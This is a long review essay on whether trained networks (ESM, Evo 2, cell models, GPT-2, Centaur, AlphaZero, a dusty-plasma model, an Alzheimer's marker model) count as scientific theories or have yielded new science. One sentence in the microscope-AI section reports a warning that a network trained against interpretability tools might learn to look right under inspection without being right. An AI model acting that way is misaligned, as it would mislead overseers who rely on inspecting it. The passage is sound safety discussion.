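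The method researchers use to look for such information affects what they find. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which residues touch. Adding activity from ESMFold's folding layers to that of ESM-2's last layer raised the probe's score by 0.318, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the folding layers compute most of the geometry. But Zhang and colleagues recovered many contacts from ESM-2 alone by changing each residue in turn and recording how the model's predictions for the others changed. Of the strongest long-range contacts they predicted this way, 80% were real, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model of related sequences.

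Biohub makes a much stronger claim for ESMC, the newer language model behind ESMFold2. It describes ESMC as the foundation of a "world model" that has internalized the physical rules of proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled 16,384 features from ESMC, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions. These labels don't establish whether ESMC has learned physical rules, since a library of protein fragments would contain the same things.

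Researchers can also build physics into a model directly. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) describes METL, which is trained on physical simulations before it is trained on experimental data. It could design working variants of a fluorescent protein after training on only 64 experimental examples. Models trained on evolutionary data remain strong on many other tasks, so the physics seems most useful when experimental data are scarce.

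### Known biology inside genome models

Evo 2 is a network trained to predict the next base, or letter, in 9.3 trillion bases of DNA from all domains of life, without labels showing where genes are. Any theory of the genome would have to include the genetic code, in which each group of three bases specifies an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues changed single bases and measured how much each change lowered the probability the network gave the sequence. Changes to the start signals of genes lowered it a lot, while changes to the third base of a group, which often leave the amino acid the same, lowered it less.

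Most organisms have three stop signals, but the genetic code of some single-celled organisms called ciliates has only one, TGA. Evo 2's ratings reflected this difference when its input included 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA, so the model apparently used the context to identify which code applied. This is closer to having learned a rule than anything in the protein tests, because the model has to treat the same three letters differently in different organisms.

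Brixi and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for known biology in one layer. They searched for features that were more active in DNA with a particular label, and found features for protein-coding regions, introns (stretches that cells cut out of a gene's message), intron boundaries, sites where regulatory proteins bind, and helices in the resulting proteins. The features for coding regions and introns also marked out genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals, though, which makes this check less demanding.

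Another feature responded to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes, and to CRISPR spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a defence. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't just memorized viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer contains no viral DNA, so the feature must be responding to the repeats around it. In an outside test, *LAMBDA* (2026) found that the feature identified prophages cleanly in some genomes but noisily in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activity.

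These checks show what the features respond to, but not whether Evo 2 uses them to make predictions. The preprint's abstract said the network "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The abstract of the journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), refers more cautiously to "representations associated with biological features".

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data because they wanted it to perform poorly on them. Its ratings then had no correlation with how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. This may be the most revealing result, because a general theory of how proteins work should carry over to those viruses. They rely on their hosts' machinery to read their genes, and their proteins obey the same physics as any others. Like ESM-2, Evo 2 seems to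 need relatives of a protein in its training data.

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, learns from laboratory measurements as well as DNA. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, trained it on human and mouse data to take in a million bases of DNA and predict thousands of measurements, such as how active each gene is and where cells cut and rejoin its RNA, a process called splicing. According to the paper, the model captures the core features of splicing, but differences between tissues remain hard to predict. Because the training data included splice sites, finding them in AlphaGenome's output is less surprising than finding them in Evo 2. The tissue differences are a better test of a theory, because a person's liver and brain cells have almost the same DNA but use it differently.

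### Cell models and simple averages

A model that predicts how a cell responds to a genetic change should capture how genes affect one another. The clearest test is to change two genes at once, since their joint effect may differ from what each does alone. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods at predicting the effects of changing one or two genes. None of the networks did better than the simple methods.

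One simple baseline in *Systema* (2025) predicts the effect of changing two genes together by averaging the cell's responses to each change alone. If switching off gene X leaves a third gene's activity at 4, and switching off gene Y leaves it at 6, the baseline predicts 5 for both together. It ignores how X and Y interact, yet across ten datasets this baseline and an even simpler one performed about as well as three leading models. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found a simple method that outperformed the best deep networks.

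Defenders of the networks can reply that these comparisons use the wrong measures. Many genetic changes probably affect cells in similar ways, such as by slowing their growth, so an average will be nearly right for most genes. A model could capture something about a particular interaction and gain little in its overall score. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) cites newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But in July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported another success for simple methods on four datasets, though on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. So far there is little reason to expect that these networks contain a theory of the cell.

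### Does biology have short laws?

Symbolic regression worked on planetary orbits because the law of gravity is short. Some biological rules are short too, such as the standard genetic code, which fits in a table of 64 entries, though ciliates use a slightly different one. Protein folding presumably follows from the physics of atoms, which can be written down briefly, but calculating a large protein's shape from that physics is extremely hard. Rosetta's handwritten energy function is a workable compromise, but it ranked decoy structures less well than AlphaFold did.

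Zhang and colleagues estimated how much space the evolutionary statistics take up. They assumed 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 residues. Each family then has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair needs a number for every combination of two amino acids:

20,000 × 32,640 × 20² ≈ 261 billion numbers

If each residue touches only about four others, a family has 512 contacts instead:

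20,000 × 512 × 20² ≈ 4 billion numbers

ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters, which is close to the second figure. This could be a coincidence, and a smaller network might do as well, but the match suggests that a large model may be a reasonably compact account of this material. Part of the saving arises because each residue in a protein generally touches few others. Much of the rest reflects which proteins evolution happened to produce. We couldn't derive that from a law of folding, just as we can't derive the masses of the planets from Newton's law of gravitation. So a network with billions of parameters might be the shortest available description of the proteins that exist, even if a few lines of physics are enough to explain how they fold.

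Large cell models don't yet have even this advantage, because an average uses far fewer numbers and often predicts about as well. Gene regulation may have no compact law, or most experiments so far may have changed genes whose effects an average captures. Biologists could learn more by choosing gene pairs whose joint effect is known to differ from the average and testing the models on new pairs of that kind.

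## Are language models theories of language or of the mind?

The most direct debate about whether a trained network is itself a theory has been in linguistics. Since the 1950s, Noam Chomsky has held that children could not learn a language as quickly as they do unless they were born with some knowledge of what grammars can be like, which he calls universal grammar. Generative linguists, who follow him, write explicit rules that build sentences out of nested phrases. Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a chapter first circulated in 2023, that language models undermine this approach and are genuine theories of language.

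### The case for language models as theories

Part of the case for treating language models as theories of language is that they learn grammar nobody built into them. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause, not because of its position in the sentence. Chomsky has long used such questions as evidence that children are born expecting rules about phrases. ChatGPT formed this one correctly in early 2023, although its developers had given it no such rule and had trained it mainly to predict the next word. Piantadosi adds that language models are precise enough to run and test. A version of GPT-2 (2019) scored nearly 90% on a standard set of grammatical tests, but supporters of the leading generative theories don't seem to have tried theirs on it.

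The rest of the case is about what training does. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one formula that covers both,

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

and fit α to measurements. If the force at distance 2 is a quarter of the force at distance 1, α is 0 and the inverse-square law wins. Fitting a parameter is then the same as comparing theories. Piantadosi thinks that training a language model also compares theories, except that there are vastly more of them and nobody wrote them down beforehand. The winner may be hard to read. The same formula can look like this:

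F = [α(r − 1) + 1] / log((eʳ)ʳ)

Few people would recognize the two laws here, but they are still in it.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the physicist got both laws from mechanics and used the fitting only as a tool to choose between them. That is true of the example, but a search can also find a law that nobody had proposed. The analogy's bigger weakness is that the physicist chose a formula that gives a readable law at either end. Training a network doesn't guarantee a readable law, as Vafa and colleagues found with orbits. So a model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily contain a theory of grammar.

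### Why these languages and not others?

Generative linguists also want a theory to specify which languages a child could acquire, and a model can predict text without doing that. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains that they are looking for a device that can describe all of these languages and no others. The theory should explain why rules that depend on phrases are everywhere in known languages, while rules that depend only on counting words are unheard of. Chomsky has compared language models to a theory in physics called "Anything goes", which accommodates every known law and every impossible one too.

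Piantadosi answers that no learner is equally good at everything. A three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, yet it predicts text badly, so even very flexible learners have tendencies that researchers can test. He also points out that Newton's laws don't explain why those are the laws. But Chomsky's complaint is that language models exclude too little, and Newton's law of gravitation excludes a great many orbits.

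The amount of training text is another problem. According to Kodner and colleagues, children encounter at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on 300 billion words and word pieces. A child would need about 30,000 years to encounter that much text. Piantadosi accepts that the gap is huge, but cites evidence that models learn most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million words and learn other things, such as facts about the world, from the rest.

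Kodner and colleagues distrust the tests behind that evidence. They examined the sentences that a popular test suite uses to check whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In two-thirds of them the subject is right next to the verb, and in the others the verb always agrees with the first noun. A model that had learned only to make the verb agree with the first noun would get a perfect score without knowing anything about phrases.

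Chomsky argued in 1957 that being grammatical is different from being likely, and GPT-2's probabilities illustrate this. It gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) attributes this to the rarer words in the second sentence and recommends comparing sentences that differ in a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" should be more probable than "is". GPT-2 gave the right verb a higher probability in every such sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one, while people get about 85% right. However, the rule "agree with the first noun" would also pick the right verb in these sentences, so this result alone doesn't show that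 GPT-2 uses phrases.

The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that people have underlying knowledge of grammar even when they make mistakes, whereas a language model has only its error-prone output. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists never observe this knowledge in people either, but infer it from what people say and judge acceptable, and that linguists could make the same kind of inference about a network.

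### The architecture as the theory

The linguist Marco Baroni, whom both sides cite, has argued that deep networks are "linguistic theories, not blank slates". On this view, the architecture is the theory, because it determines before training which grammars a network will learn more easily. Different architectures therefore make different predictions. Kodner and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which several kinds of network learned from a small dataset consistent with both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, learned the linear one.

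This is awkward for Piantadosi, who cites Baroni but also says that language models learn with relatively few constraints. If transformers succeed because of preferences in their design, they don't show that a learner can do without any. Such preferences wouldn't prove Chomsky right either, since they can help with language without being specific to it. But Baroni's view makes Chomsky's objection testable, because an architecture that is a good theory of which languages people can learn should have trouble learning the ones they can't.

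### Training models on impossible languages

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They cited only one experimental paper, a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of network could learn agreement even in partly reversed sentences.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more broadly. They took about as much English text as a child encounters and made each language by altering every sentence according to a rule. For each language, they trained five new copies of GPT-2's smallest version from different random starting values, then measured each copy's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences in that language. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely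 next words. The table shows roughly what some of the rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf".

| Rule | Example | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every sentence at random | very his bookshelf He messy cleans | Highest |
| Use one fixed shuffle for each sentence length | messy He bookshelf his cleans very | Next highest |
| Reorder within groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Close to English |
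| Reverse the sentence | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Fairly close to the control |
| Put the verb's ending four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s | Almost the same as the control |

The controls were ordinary English with the same extra markers. They always had the lowest perplexity, though sometimes by a tiny margin. For the rule about verb endings, Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured the surprisal of the ending, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. An ending with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal was lowest when the ending came right after the verb. The models also learned the rule that required counting to four, though less well, and by similar internal means. When the researchers replaced some of a model's activity for a singular subject with its activity for a plural one, the predicted ending changed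 to match, whichever rule the model had learned.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They emphasize that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest ones were hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and a separate shuffle for each sentence length in effect gives the model many artificial languages to learn at once.

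They are right about the random shuffle, which destroys information, so even a perfect predictor would have a higher perplexity on it. But anyone who knows the rule for a fixed shuffle can undo it, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on the shuffled text and on English. The difference must therefore come from how easily GPT-2 learns each. Still, most learners would presumably find it harder to learn many arbitrary word orders than to learn one, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 shares people's preferences in particular.

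Hunter objects to the experiment with verb endings. It compares an ending four words after the verb with one right next to it, but linguists' claim is about rules that count words versus rules that depend on phrases. In a fairer test, both rules would move the ending away from the verb. The rule that depends on phrases would put it after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf -s with glee". The rule that counts words would put it four words after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee -s".

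*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) later extended the work to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in the English version. In 11 languages, the models had lower average perplexity on the natural language than on any of its shuffled or reversed versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But the models didn't separate natural languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder than English reordered in groups of three. A classifier that used only perplexity to tell the two groups apart scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

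Yang and colleagues also trained models on noun-phrase word orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity was no higher for these than for orders that do occur, and it was lower than for the natural languages, probably because the researchers applied each order without exceptions, which made the text more predictable. A second test measured how strongly each model preferred sentences in its own word order to the same sentences in the other order. Models trained on the unattested orders did worse on this test than models trained on natural text, so the two measures gave conflicting results.

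Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a much more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They applied six alterations to Wikipedia text in nine languages, and the natural version was easier for GPT-2 to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). When they swapped the first and third words of every sentence, the natural version was easier in just two languages. This count treats tiny and large gaps alike, and most pairs of learning curves almost coincided. The experiment therefore suggests that most of these alterations made little difference to GPT-2's learning.

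The disagreement may come from technical choices. Ziv and colleagues divided text into units differently from the earlier studies and used a different training schedule. They admit that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that an explanation of why human languages are as they are shouldn't depend on such details. Such dependence would be a serious problem for Baroni's view, because the theory would have to include the training schedule as well as the architecture. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again reports differences in how well models learn natural and impossible languages.

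GPT-2 therefore seems to have a mild preference for languages in which related words stay close together, and Chomsky's claim is too strong as stated. But this preference is much weaker than the limits Chomsky attributes to people. The evidence about people is also indirect. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) points out that nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language.

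### Language models as tools for linguists

Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are not a complete theory of language, and that nobody has one. But they reject the comparison with Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could fit any planetary path. They think the models have already shown that a learner can pick up a great deal of grammatical structure from statistics, which many linguists thought impossible.

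Kallini and Potts describe how linguists could use the models without calling them theories. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, study the models' preferences, and state how some part of the model corresponds to something in people. For instance, many language models have near-perfect memory for long stretches of text. If weakening that memory made a model worse at impossible languages but not at natural ones, this would support the idea that limits on human memory shape grammar, which psychologists could then test on people.

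### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to use a language model as a model of the mind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2025. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices, and wrote out each participant's session in ordinary English. In one common type of experiment, people choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts they have to learn. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each person's next choice.

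Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models in nearly every experiment. Those models are usually short formulas for a single task, such as a formula for how much a win raises a person's estimate of a slot machine. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the cover story or added a third slot machine. Training made its internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans, although the training data contained no scans.

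Critics soon looked for tasks on which Centaur and people would differ. Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, when most people manage about seven, and that it would give reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices participants had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the recorded choices that don't depend on understanding the task.

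Another group, led by Sabrina Namazova, had Centaur simulate a participant from start to finish. When Centaur predicts a real person's next choice, it is given all of that person's earlier choices. In the simulation it had to build on its own earlier choices instead, and its behaviour departed systematically from people's. Networks that predicted orbits from their own output drifted off course in much the same way.

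The project did produce something closer to a theory in one case, an experiment in which people chose between products using ratings from several experts. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple written model did not, and revised the written model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised model describes how people weigh the ratings. Kodner and colleagues would presumably call it the theory and Centaur the tool.

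### From matching behaviour to sharing a mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticize a pattern of argument that they find throughout research on networks and the brain. Its premise is that if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do. Researchers then find a correlation and conclude that the model does what people do. The argument is valid, but the premise is false, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, just as a digital clock and a mechanical one can show the same time all day.

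A more plausible premise is that if a model and a person share a mechanism, their behaviour will match. But inferring a shared mechanism from matching behaviour would then be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of applying their premise selectively. Changes too small for people to see can lead a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers then tend to say that the network needs improvement, when by their own reasoning they should be equally ready to conclude that it doesn't see as people do.

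Scientists rarely have deductive proof, and a match between a model's behavior and people's can still be some evidence of a shared mechanism, as in the no-miracles argument. But a network with 70 billion parameters, trained on ten million human choices, could probably match people without sharing their mechanism. The digit test is more informative because we would expect a system without human memory limits to fail it, and Centaur failed it.

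The same caution applies to brain data. Piantadosi cites a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly all the predictable variation in brain responses to sentences. This shows that the models carry information related to those responses, but not that the brain processes sentences the way the models do.

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, consider networks that recognize objects in pictures and also predict the activity of neurons in the visual system. They think researchers should say which feature of such a network is supposed to be true of the brain, rather than ask whether the network explains vision in general. No one thinks that networks and brains have the same number of units or learn in the same way, but some researchers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas of the brain. Sexton and Love tested this in 2022 by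 replacing a network's activity with recorded brain activity. Activity from early visual areas supported recognition only when it went into a late layer, which counts against that correspondence. But a network can process information in a different order from the brain and still help to explain something else, such as how people learn to tell similar objects apart.

### What each side means by "theory"

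Piantadosi counts a language model as a theory because it is an exact, working account of how words follow one another, and observations can show it to be wrong. This is close to the semantic view of theories, which doesn't require a theory to be stated in sentences. For Kodner and colleagues, a theory has to give people an explanation they can understand, so a network that no one has interpreted can't be a theory, however well it predicts. Chomsky instead judges a theory by which languages it rules out.

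These last two demands often appear together, but a model could meet one without the other. Suppose a network could learn any natural language from ten million words but failed to learn any language whose rules depend on counting. It would meet Chomsky's demand much better than GPT-2 does, even if nobody could explain the failure. Kodner and colleagues would still want an explanation. To find one, researchers could change the architecture one part at a time until the network learned to count, and then ask whether people have anything that corresponds to that part.

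## Have people learned new science from a trained model?

Recovering a known law from a network, as researchers have done with gravitation, shows that a method can work but adds nothing to physics. To show that people have learned new science from a model, researchers need a new idea that came from studying the model and is supported by evidence independent of it. The dark-matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted was new, but the only evidence for it came from a simulated universe.

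### Microscope AI

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has proposed using networks as scientific instruments, an idea called microscope AI that Evan Hubinger describes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Developers would train a network to predict some part of the world and then study its internal activity to find out what it had learned. People would decide how to use that knowledge instead of letting the network act. Part of the appeal is safety, because a network trained only to predict doesn't select its outputs for their effect on readers.

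The proposal works only if networks contain knowledge that people lack, people can extract it, and their tools show the network accurately. Hubinger discusses a separate proposal to use interpretability tools to give a network feedback during training, and warns that the network might then learn to look right when inspected with those tools without being right.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

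The most direct attempt to learn from a network in this way used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They treated a concept as a direction v in that activity and looked for the simplest direction that satisfied

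v · (activity on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity on a worse line)

at every step, where "simplest" means that the absolute values of the numbers in v have the smallest possible sum. They did this for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Most of the resulting concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. This measures novelty only indirectly, since strong players may know ideas that rarely appear in a sample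 of games.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the scores are anonymous.

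| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn hasn't moved. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but the grandmaster had missed this way of doing it and called AlphaZero's idea "clever".

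So the model supplied the positions and the moves, and people supplied the search method, the filters and the teaching. The test of the grandmasters is less convincing, because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The early version of the network improved less when the researchers trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and that it is hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero, but nobody has stated it as a general principle that others could test.

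### A theorem about knots

An earlier case from mathematics did produce such a statement. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, studied two ways of describing a knot. One is the signature, a whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. The other is a list of geometric quantities, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Mathematicians suspected the two were related but didn't know how.

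The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a relation existed. They then measured how strongly the predictions responded to each input. Three numbers mattered far more than the rest, all of them describing the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it was close to twice the signature, with a gap limited by the volume. They found counterexamples to that conjecture, revised it, and proved that

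|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

where c is a constant and the injectivity radius is roughly half the length of the shortest closed loop in the space.

This case clearly meets the criterion, because the relation was new and its proof doesn't depend on the network. However, the network's contribution was small. The mathematicians used it to learn that a relation probably existed and which inputs to look at, but they defined the slope, repaired the conjecture and found the proof themselves. A proof also settles the matter conclusively, which no experiment in physics or biology can do.

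### Forces in a dusty plasma

A plasma is a gas of charged particles, and a dusty plasma also contains specks of solid matter, as in Saturn's rings. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) floated 9 to 18 tiny plastic spheres in an argon plasma and recorded their motion in three dimensions. The final version appeared in PNAS in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.

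Each sphere picks up a negative charge, so the spheres repel one another. But ions streaming downwards gather below each sphere and form a patch of positive charge. The patch below a higher sphere can attract a lower one without an equal pull in return. Physicists call such forces non-reciprocal. They don't violate Newton's third law, because the spheres also exchange momentum with the surrounding plasma.

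The researchers built much of the physics into their model. They assumed that a sphere's horizontal acceleration has three parts:

acceleration = forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − drag × velocity

A small network learned each of the three parts, and together the networks predicted accelerations in data not used for training, with an R² above 0.99. This showed only that the sum was right, since an error in one part could cancel an error in another. The researchers therefore calculated each sphere's mass in two ways, once from the drag and once from the forces between spheres, and the results agreed.

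Theorists had already predicted the non-reciprocal forces, so confirming them was not a discovery. The surprises came from fitting a standard formula for repulsion in a plasma to the forces the network had learned. In the simplest theory, the distance over which the repulsion fades depends only on the plasma, but in the experiment it varied by nearly a factor of three between pairs of spheres and was longer for larger ones, as an earlier study of vibrating dust had also found.

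The other surprise was how a sphere's charge depended on its mass. Two spheres at the same height should reach the same voltage, which makes charge proportional to diameter, or to the cube root of mass. A sphere eight times as heavy should therefore have twice the charge. But the researchers found that charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the experiment, and that the power rose with gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, the heavier sphere has more than five times the charge. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, the obvious explanation, should push the power below one third.

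To check that their method hadn't created this result, the researchers simulated spheres that obeyed the usual charge law and analysed the simulation the same way. The method recovered the simulated masses and charges well. Justin Burton, a senior member of the team, said in an Emory University announcement (2025) that they had shown AI can be used to discover new physics. PNAS later gave the paper one of its annual prizes, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

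Of the cases from natural science, this one comes closest to meeting the criterion. The data came from real experiments, the charge result contradicts a common assumption, and the team checked for errors in several ways. But all the evidence about charge depends on the same networks and fitted formula. Another laboratory could settle the matter by measuring the charges with a different method.

### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

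Claims from medicine are newer and rest on less evidence. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA, including the methyl groups attached to it, which affect how active genes are. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how the classifier does this.

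Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity in the model's last layer into features, and found nine that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Doctors had been interested in fragment length mainly for detecting cancer.

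Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that didn't need Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. They tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. Its score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

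| Measures used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The length classifier scored only 0.78 on a small group, and its interval overlaps heavily with the one for methylation, so the test doesn't firmly establish that length is the better marker. Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the classifier doesn't respond to brain disease in general. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could still reflect something other than Alzheimer's, such as how the blood samples were collected.

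On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That seems premature. The idea came from the model and may well be new, but 25 people are too few to confirm it. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time, and those could provide better evidence. Another model, FINGERS-7B, has identified new markers for the stage before memory symptoms, according to MIT's Picower Institute. Those markers will need the same kind of confirmation.

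### Worth pursuing before worth believing

The evidence for the Alzheimer's marker is too weak for doctors to rely on, but it may be strong enough to justify a larger study. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) distinguishes accepting an idea, which means treating it as knowledge, from pursuing it, which means spending time and money investigating it. Pursuing an idea can be reasonable even if it is probably false.

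Their model is a cost-benefit calculation. An investigation can end with scientists accepting the idea, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and each outcome has some value V:

expected benefit = V(accept) × P(accept) + V(reject) × P(reject) + V(undecided) × P(undecided)

The idea is worth pursuing if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Suppose confirming a marker is worth 100 units, ruling it out is worth 10, and an unclear result is worth nothing. A marker picked from a long list might have a 5% chance of being confirmed, a 75% chance of being ruled out and a 20% chance of giving an unclear result, so the expected benefit is 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. If the study costs 15, it isn't worth doing. Now suppose a network relies on the marker, and this raises the chance of confirming it to 15% and lowers the chance of ruling it out to 65%. The expected benefit rises to 21.5 and the study becomes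 worthwhile, although it will still probably rule the marker out.

A model can also be worth pursuing because it suggests ideas that lead to further discoveries, or because it speeds up research. Biologists can get a predicted protein structure from AlphaFold in seconds, when an experiment might take months, and use the prediction to plan the experiment. This helps them whether or not AlphaFold has learned any new concepts.

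Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness". AlphaFold sometimes predicts a definite shape for a protein region that has none, which could lead biologists to look for a mechanism that doesn't exist. Predictions that are easy to get can also draw effort away from harder questions, such as how proteins fold.

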